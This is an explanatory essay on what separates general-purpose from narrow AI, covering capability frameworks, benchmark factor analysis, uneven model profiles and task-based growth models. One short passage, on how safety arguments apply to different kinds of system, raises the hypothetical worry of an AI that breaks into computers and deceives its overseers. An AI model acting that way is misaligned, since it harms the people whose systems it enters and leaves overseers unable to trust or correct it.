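# General-purpose and narrow AI: what breadth of capability changes for the economy and for safety

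## What separates a general AI system from a narrow one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. Stockfish, a chess engine, plays chess better than any person and does nothing else. AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It does this better than the world's top scientists and has no other use. ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models trained on enormous amounts of text, can draft a contract, find the bug in a program, translate a poem or explain how AlphaFold works.

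Narrow AI systems, such as Stockfish and AlphaFold, can do one task or a small, specified set of tasks, however well they do them. General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many distinct tasks, including some that nobody built them for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) must also match people at most or all cognitive tasks. Economists, safety researchers and legislators all rely on these distinctions but draw the lines in different places.

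The difference starts in training. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the network scores better at some task. A chess program is scored on chess, so it learns only chess, and developers who want a different skill have to train again. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) writes that no person could foresee a top chess program's moves, but that it will predictably do nothing except play chess.

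Language models also start from a single training task, predicting the next piece of text. Aguirre makes a good argument that calling them narrow for that reason, as some people have, is misleading. The text contains proofs, recipes, court judgments and computer code, so a model that predicts all of it well has to learn something of each. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further and suggests that language is an “AGI-complete” task, one that opens the way to a much wider range of abilities once a system has mastered it. People are different, since someone who loses the power of speech after brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess.

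### Breadth, depth and autonomy

A general AI system differs from a narrow one in breadth, which is how many different tasks it can do competently, though people often say "general" when they mean "powerful". Breadth is separate from depth, which is how well a system does a given task, and from autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person directing each step.

The best-known attempt to pull breadth and depth apart dates from 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a grid called “Levels of AGI”, with depth down the side and breadth across the top. They filled it in with the systems of the day:

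| Level | Depth | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
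| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system with adults who have the skill in question. A model's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. A general system must perform at a given level on *most* cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. So a model could be superhuman at one kind of mathematics, sit below the median skilled adult at most other things, and still rate only as "Emerging". Morris and colleagues did not fix what share of tasks counts as most, but they expected it to be very high and short of 100%, because no human is good at everything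 either. They also left open which tasks belong on the list.

The language models of 2023 appear in the grid twice, as emerging general AI and, for a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding, as competent narrow AI. This is because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, so a system's generality depends on the standard. ChatGPT was broad when measured against an unskilled person but narrow when measured against the median skilled adult. Anyone who calls a system general should therefore also state how well it has to do a task before the task counts.

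The grid's weakness is that it has only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 1 means a single speciality, 2 a family of closely related tasks such as board games, 3 several different domains, 4 the majority of human cognitive domains and 5 all of them. The scale helps with borderline cases such as AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go. Morris and colleagues class AlphaZero as narrow, while Aguirre lists a close relative, MuZero, as general-purpose. A score of 2 seems about right for both. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, also criticises the grid for lacking a settled procedure for revising its levels or choosing its tests, both of which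 remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from the grid, running from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels workable, but the people who deploy a system still choose the level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores show how much a system's autonomy and generality can differ. On their scales from 0 to 5, they give a Waymo self-driving car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, ChatGPT-3.5 (the 2022 version) 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, and AlphaGo 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. These scores are the two researchers' judgements and aren't based on a test. The ordering still seems right, since the car acts on its own far more than the chatbot does and can do far fewer things.

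With breadth, depth and autonomy each either low or high, there are eight combinations, and all eight exist. The placements below are rough.

| Breadth | Depth | Autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| narrow | weak | low | SHRDLU, which obeyed typed commands about toy blocks |
| narrow | weak | high | an early robot vacuum cleaner |
| narrow | strong | low | AlphaFold, which predicts a structure when a scientist asks for one |
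| narrow | strong | high | a Waymo car |
| broad | weak | low | ChatGPT in 2022 |
| broad | weak | high | AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a language model choose its own next steps |
| broad | strong | low | a leading 2026 model that answers questions in a chat window |
| broad | strong | high | the same model with control of a computer and a job that takes all day |

The last two rows contain the same model. Autonomy depends heavily on what people connect a model to and how often they check on it, so it can change in an afternoon without retraining. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar point about tools and memory, and recommend that evaluators reassess a system whenever it enters a new setting.

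### AGI as an overlap

Aguirre reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and draws them as three overlapping circles. Intelligence here means competence at cognitive tasks, which is close to depth. Many systems have only one or two of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous and competent but narrow, and an early chatbot was general but needed a person to prompt it and check the answer. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that only humans combined all three at a high level. A system with all three could replace a worker outright, so Aguirre places the main economic reward where all three circles overlap. Aguirre also places the gravest risks there, and proposes keeping AI out of that region.

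The picture is useful for checking arguments about AGI, because many of them depend on something other than breadth. For example, the argument that AGI would be dangerous because it would pursue long plans with nobody watching depends mostly on autonomy. A fairly narrow system with the same autonomy might pose much of the same danger.

But Aguirre's picture also makes AGI harder to reach than the grid does. Morris and colleagues classify a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. A model that could do every cognitive task, but whose owners only let it answer questions, would count as AGI on their grid and fall outside Aguirre's overlap. OpenAI is closer to Aguirre, since its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

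Definitions of AGI also differ in how well a system must perform, so two people can agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues think their "Competent" level, which matches the median skilled adult on most tasks, is probably the best fit for many existing definitions, but they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional". Aguirre's "full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which Aguirre concedes no human can do.

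### Three things that people call general

So far “general” has described a single system that does many tasks. People also use the word for two other things, which causes a lot of confusion.

A collection of narrow systems can also cover many tasks. Aguirre thinks that for nearly any well-defined task, developers could construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. A thousand such systems would cover a wide range of tasks, though none of them would be versatile. The boundary between a collection and a single general system is blurry in practice, because modern AI products already combine a central model with narrower ones, search tools and ordinary software. One practical test is to assign a task that nobody planned for. A general system will make some attempt at it, while a collection will need someone to build a new part first.

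The other is what economists call a general-purpose technology, of which electricity is the standard example. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list the usual criteria, which are that the technology keeps improving, spreads throughout the economy, and gives rise to complementary inventions. None of these requires the technology itself to be versatile. Electric current carries energy, and the variety is in the lamps, motors and refrigerators that people invented to use it. Machine learning, the method of training systems on data, arguably met the criteria before any versatile model existed, since engineers had used it to build separate narrow products for speech recognition, image processing and news feeds. Versatility is also not sufficient, because a model that could do anything would still fail the second criterion if hardly anyone used it.

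A forecast can hold for a single general AI system but fail for a collection of narrow tools or for a general-purpose technology such as electricity. One example is the prediction that AI will do most office work, including kinds that do not exist yet. This is plausible for a single general system of sufficient depth, because a firm that invents a new job can try the system on it immediately. For a collection of narrow tools, the prediction covers only the jobs that developers have already built for, and adding each new one takes time and money. Electricity only powered the equipment that office workers used. Comparing AI with electricity can also make forecasts of AI's spread too slow. Factory owners took decades to redesign their plants around electric motors, and their experience is a good guide to AI to the extent that people must devise all the complementary inventions themselves. It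 is a weaker guide if AI can devise some of them, which electricity could not.

Safety arguments also differ in whether they apply to a general model, a collection of narrow tools, or electricity. One common worry is that a single system could break into computers, deceive its overseers and plan over several weeks. The danger comes from combining these skills, so three separate programs with one skill each do not pose it unless a person or another piece of software joins them up, and electricity does not pose it at all. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly expect specialised systems to cause trouble mostly inside their own domain, and general ones to carry risks from one sector to another. Other arguments apply to electricity and a general model but not to the collection. A power cut stops every business on the grid at once, and a fault in one model that thousands of firms rely on could do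 something similar, but a thousand separately built tools are unlikely to fail on the same day.

When reading press coverage of AI, it matters whether a result came from one system or several. In September 2026, within days of releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the proof is computer-checked. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that a different and stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. Counting the discovery among Astra's abilities therefore treats OpenAI's whole range of models as a single system.

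### The leading models in late 2026

The leading models of late 2026 are general-purpose AI by the definition above. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work among the model's strengths. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes demonstrations in which Astra laid out printed circuit boards, wrote code for three-dimensional designs and put working web applications online from a written request. The same article reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor at customer support and at reasoning over long documents. In November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century question about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language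 in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Some people in the industry now call this AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced after Astra's release that “AGI has arrived”, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said “I do think we're there”. The AGI Society, which quotes both, notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was already here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's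 Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists what he considers missing, including learning from new experience, reliable memory and consistency.

Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" should measure. Agüera y Arcas, who told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, counts breadth and requires very little depth. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. LeCun's examples are driving and robotics, whereas Morris and colleagues deliberately left physical skills out of their requirements. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who embraced AGI early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first, a requirement about how a system learns rather than how many tasks it can do. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman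 recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single point in time that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all."

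## Is broad capability one ability or many?

A general-purpose model can attempt far more tasks than anyone has time to test. How much this matters depends on whether abilities rise together. If models that get better at mathematics also get better at law, coding and chemistry, a few tests are enough to predict performance on other tasks. If abilities rise separately, a forecaster who extrapolates from mathematics scores may be badly wrong about office work, and a safety tester may miss a dangerous skill they didn't test for.

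In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on the others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies Spearman's idea to language models. A single dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, and the figure for language models is usually higher. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's 2024 analysis of 591 models, which Krakauer cites, put it at about 66%.

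### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, meaning a standard test with a fixed set of questions. In outline, the analyst then does the following:

1. Rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its typical spread is 1. A test marked out of 100 and a test marked out of 2,000 now count equally.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tests rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.
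3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. This is the general factor.
4. Subtract it and look at what remains. If the coding tests still move together, for example, there may be a second factor for coding.

A simple formula shows how the correlations turn into a percentage. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first dimension accounts for (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K of the variation. Twelve tests with correlations of 0.79 give 81%. Twelve unrelated tests give only 8%. (Krakauer's method, principal component analysis, counts all the variation in the scores, while factor analysis proper counts only the part that tests share, so percentages from the two are not strictly comparable.)

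A large general factor does not prove that a single ability exists. Spearman's critics pointed out that if each test draws on many small skills, and the tests overlap in the skills they need, scores will correlate without a single ability behind them. For language models, size is another explanation. Larger models do better at nearly everything, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the "capabilities" researchers extract from correlated scores often reflect model size. People who take intelligence tests do not differ in any comparable way.

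### One dominant factor in 2026

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran the analysis on a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, covering 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort, so the same model can appear several times. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or the use of software tools over many steps. The main results are based on only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

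The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared. Release date alone accounted for about half of the differences between models on this factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from a small rise to a drop of 33 percentage points.

So much of what looks like general ability is newer models beating older ones. This is still useful to forecasters, because it means abilities have tended to improve together. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month.

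Zhu then tested whether the four economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks do not. Under a rule set in advance, which keeps a factor only if it stands out more than it would in random data, they do not. A second test, which tried to predict each economic benchmark's scores from the other eleven benchmarks, gave a different result. A single index, the average of the other scores, explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The gain is small but probably not due to chance, at least under the linear methods, which fitted the data best. Under methods based on decision trees, the single index predicted better.

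The three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better, so the extra structure is not limited to paid work. As Zhu points out, the two tests also differ in sensitivity. With 96 rows, the first test can detect a second factor only if it is large, while the second test requires only a modest gain in prediction. One ability is a good approximation for these benchmarks, though it misses some real structure. The 77% figure leaves more room for error than it may seem to, since the typical miss was nearly half of the usual spread between models.

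### Did reasoning models split the factor?

Krakauer followed the general factor through time, with four older tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (coding).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
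| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that developers had stopped all building models the same way, so that skill at long chains of reasoning began to be less closely correlated with skill at recall.

That may be right, but four models are too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges. One unusual model could produce the whole drop. The tests could also contribute to it. By late 2024 the best models scored close to full marks on several of them, and when every model scores about 95%, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Correlations between scores then fall even if the underlying abilities are still correlated.

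The split looks much smaller than a fall from 92% to 64% implies. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component still explained more than 90% of the variance. Pooling has the opposite flaw of inflating the figure, because it mixes old models that did badly on every test with new ones that do well. With the date trend removed, the figure was 81%. Zhu's newer data, which cover many more models, still show one dominant factor almost two years after o1.

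Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is subtracted, most of the remaining correlations among the five tests are negative, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. The average is weak evidence of this because the five tests have almost equal weights in the factor. Each model's remaining scores must therefore sum to roughly zero, and five quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever the data. The correlations that stay positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and coding (0.53), are more interesting.

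### An uneven profile

A set of models can show a strong general factor and still perform terribly on some tasks, because factor analysis begins by discarding each test's average score. Suppose that three models score 90, 94 and 98 in mathematics, and 2, 4 and 6 at counting objects in pictures. The scores on the two tests correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation, even though all three models are very bad at counting. Factor analysis only compares models with one another, so finding out what any one model is good at requires looking at its actual scores.

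*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built over a century of factor analysis.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
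| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

People often call this uneven profile "jagged". GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing what it has just learned. Workarounds can partly hide such a gap. For example, a user can paste a whole project into every prompt so that the model does not need to remember it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality.

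The total depends on some debatable choices. Equal weights are one option among many, and the test descriptions leave room for graders to disagree. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already scores 10 out of 10 in mathematics, so Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis a year later would not add any points.

Later models have improved at their strongest abilities by much more than the Hendrycks scale can record, while some of their weak abilities have remained weak. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the regions in a drawing or the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which ranks high in reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. In October, *DecoyCount* (2026) tested six models on counting in images that contain tempting wrong answers. GPT-6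 Astra came first with 43%. A hint in the prompt added 22 points, so part of the difficulty was working out what to count. Both tests target known weaknesses, so their results don't translate into points on the Hendrycks scale. Demis Hassabis still listed memory among the missing pieces in October 2026.

Some weaknesses are hard to test for. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, though he says most feedback from other users was also negative.

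### When weaknesses count for more

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can mislead. A system with 90% overall and nothing for storing memories would in effect have amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to fix this by changing the average. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness point for point. Fourati uses the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent p:

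M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities. When p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. When p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p approaches −∞, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's "coherence" score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

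Take two systems with four abilities each. One scores 60 on everything. The other scores 100, 100, 30 and 10.

| Measure | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 60 | 42 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60 | 26 |
| Weakest score | 60 | 10 |
| Coherence score | 60 | 42 |

On the Hendrycks profiles, GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is Fourati's figure, which is one point above the total in the table of abilities.

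The principle is sensible, but the 24% is fragile. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If its score for storing memories were 1% instead, a difference no user would notice, the geometric mean would be about 39%. The choice of tests matters just as much. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, gets a coherence score of 67% on a set of 17 benchmarks, though Fourati stresses that this score measures only what those benchmarks cover.

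The right value of p also depends on the use. For a job that needs all four abilities, the uneven system may be nearly worthless, and economists make the same argument about weak links in production. A mathematician who needs only one of the abilities would much rather have the system that scores 100 on it. Someone worried about misuse should also look first at a system's highest scores, which any average will obscure.

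### Right once and right every time

The scores so far give the share of questions a model gets right, but a model's performance can also vary from one attempt to the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The team ran 18 models repeatedly on the questions, which come in families of four close variants.

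On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. With several tries, they solved every family at least once. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. Among twelve representative models that Kelly and colleagues plot, the weakest scored 18.6% under the same rule.

Some of that fall occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of answers. A model that is right 97% of the time, and makes errors at random, will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and twenty in a row 54% of the time. A model can therefore score very well on single questions and still be a poor choice for a long job that nobody checks.

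Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed in at least one of four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail everyday questions in general. Google reports in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models made significant progress on the exam in six months, so the pattern of errors will probably last longer than the scores. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

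The best model can depend on how much consistency matters. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents five attempts at each of a set of engineering tasks in unfamiliar software. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra solved 15 tasks on all five attempts, compared with 9 for Opus. Opus is therefore the better choice for a team that can check the results and try again, and Astra for a team that gets one attempt.

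### Predicting an untested ability

Because benchmark scores are correlated, a model's average on existing tests gives a decent first guess at its rank on a new test of a familiar kind, such as another benchmark of professional office work. But when Zhu predicted scores on one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Zhu did not hide all four at once, which would have been a harder test of whether academic scores predict performance at work.

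The evidence is much weaker for an ability unlike any that the benchmarks test. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. One factor dominated the scores on the other twelve, but those scores gave no information about vision, where Kelly and colleagues found most of the errors.

Correlations between skills can't show how good a model is at a skill nobody has tested. They may suggest that next year's model will be better than this year's at some untested laboratory skill, but not whether it will be useless or expert. Finding that out takes at least one direct test, after which the general index can help track changes. The correlations can also fail for new models, because they describe models that developers have already built. A developer who trains a model hard on one skill can push that skill far ahead of the rest.

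This makes the general factor more useful in safety testing for flagging possible dangers than for ruling them out. A jump in the overall index is a good reason to suspect that untested skills have jumped too, and to test the dangerous ones. A low or flat index is much weaker evidence of safety, because a single skill can rise without moving the average much. This is one reason general systems are hard to certify.

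## Why do the last few tasks matter so much for economic growth?

For a job that needs several abilities, a system's worst score can matter more than its best. Many economists think whole economies work similarly. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones's point that the computer on your desk has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but you are not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate, and most of the work in an economy isn't calculation.

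Economists call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links." The idea draws heavily on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. One brittle seal was enough to destroy the shuttle in 1986, however good its other parts were.

### The task model

In a task model, output requires many tasks, and either people or machines do each one. The usual formula is

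Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task, and α₁ to αₙ are weights that add up to 1. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms increase their relative use of it by about σ%. When σ is 0, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, just as a car needs one engine and four wheels and gains nothing from a fifth wheel. When σ is 1, the extra use exactly offsets the lower price, so the task's share of spending stays the same. When σ is between 0 and 1, a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending.

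This is the generalised mean that Fourati used to score AI systems, with (σ−1)/σ as the exponent. The case σ = 0.5 gives an exponent of −1, which is the harmonic mean, and the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + … + αₙ/Yₙ

Each task contributes one term to the right-hand side, and a scarce task contributes a large one. If the output of task 1 grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero but the other terms don't change, so 1/Y stays above zero and total output stays finite. The same holds for any σ below 1, because the exponent is negative. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task would make total output infinite.

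The σ = 0.5 case works like a journey in which you drive for an hour and then walk for an hour. Even an infinitely fast car would only halve the travel time.

### What happens when some tasks become free

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, each with a weight of 0.1 and one worker who produces 1 unit. Then 1/Y = 10 × 0.1 = 1, so output is 1. If AI can do five of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, their terms fall to zero, 1/Y falls to 0.5, and output doubles to 2. If the five displaced workers then move to the other five tasks, each of those tasks has two workers and produces 2 units, so 1/Y = 5 × 0.1/2 = 0.25 and output is 4.

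In a competitive market, a task's share of total costs equals its share of the sum on the right-hand side. In general, if the tasks that become free made up a share s of total costs, the sum shrinks to (1−s) times its old value, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s).

That calculation keeps the inputs to the other tasks fixed. If people did all the tasks at the start, a fraction 1−s of workers did the remaining ones. When everyone moves to those tasks, each has 1/(1−s) times as many workers and produces 1/(1−s) times as much. This multiplies output by 1/(1−s) a second time, for a total factor of 1/(1−s)².

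| Share of costs that becomes free (s) | Output if other inputs stay fixed | Output if the freed workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last column shows an upper limit, because it assumes that the workers can do their new jobs immediately and need no extra tools, land or energy. In reality, one of these would become the next weak link long before output rose 10,000-fold.

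The first row matches an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk by Jones (2026). Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The same two-percentage-point gain has a much larger effect near full coverage, where moving from 97% to 99% raises output from 33 times its original level to 100 times.

Forecasts of growth therefore depend heavily on breadth. Suppose that 99 narrow systems each make a different 1% of the economy free. Any one of them alone adds only about 1% to output, however well it does its task. A forecaster who values them separately and adds up the results will predict that output roughly doubles, but together they multiply output by 100. A general system could raise output far more than any single narrow one, if it does nearly everything well enough and cheaply enough.

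"Nearly everything" has to include physical work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider an AI that does all cognitive work in unlimited amounts, and assume that this work accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, GDP rises by a little under a fifth. Morris and colleagues would count such a system as artificial general intelligence, because they don't require physical skills.

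The figure is so low partly because the calculation assumes that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs, doubling the labour there, and were as productive as the people already doing those jobs, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. That is still small for an economy in which thinking is unlimited and free.

### What automation did in the past

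Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to ask how much of past growth came from automation. In their version, a firm switches a task from people to machines when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting better at the task while people improve slowly if at all. Jones and Tonetti note that a graduate today who had to write an essay or invert a matrix without a computer would probably do it little better than a graduate in 1950.

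To apply this to real data, they needed to know how many tasks machines were doing in each decade, which no official statistics record. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could do in principle, and then to estimate how far each task was automated at various dates. For American private business, the estimated average level of automation rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

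They combined these estimates with official figures on output, labour and capital. They also assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks which are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. On these assumptions, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

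Jones and Tonetti then imagined that automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at their historical pace but only at the one-third of tasks they already did. In this scenario, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 (the rise in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) disappears. Most of the growth therefore depended on machines spreading to new tasks rather than improving at old ones.

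The 87% estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. Jones and Tonetti themselves call their use of ChatGPT to estimate the pace of automation a "heroic measurement". If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between the improvement of machines and people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation contributed much. The numbers have also changed between drafts. In a February talk summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation.

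### Two simulations of the future

In Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, new ideas speed up automation, and automation speeds up the search for ideas. They ran two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 percentage points.

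| | AI continues the past | AI makes every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | runs away to infinity just before 2060 |

No real economy can have infinite income, so the last entry means that growth becomes faster than the model can describe. In newer runs, shown in Jones's slides from May, growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040.

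Jones and Tonetti also considered three cases for the last few tasks: machines eventually do all of them, machines never manage 3% of all tasks, or the share of tasks machines do approaches 100% without reaching it. At the slower speed, the three cases look much the same for about 75 years, and after that growth depends on which one holds. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at them, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. If machines do everything, growth explodes. At the faster speed, growth explodes unless people must always do some of the tasks.

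So weak links delay the gains without necessarily making them small. Jones thinks the delay may not apply to the harms.

### Is σ really so low?

Almost every result so far depends on σ. These are the gains in GDP that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for different values, with other inputs fixed:

| σ | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
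| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

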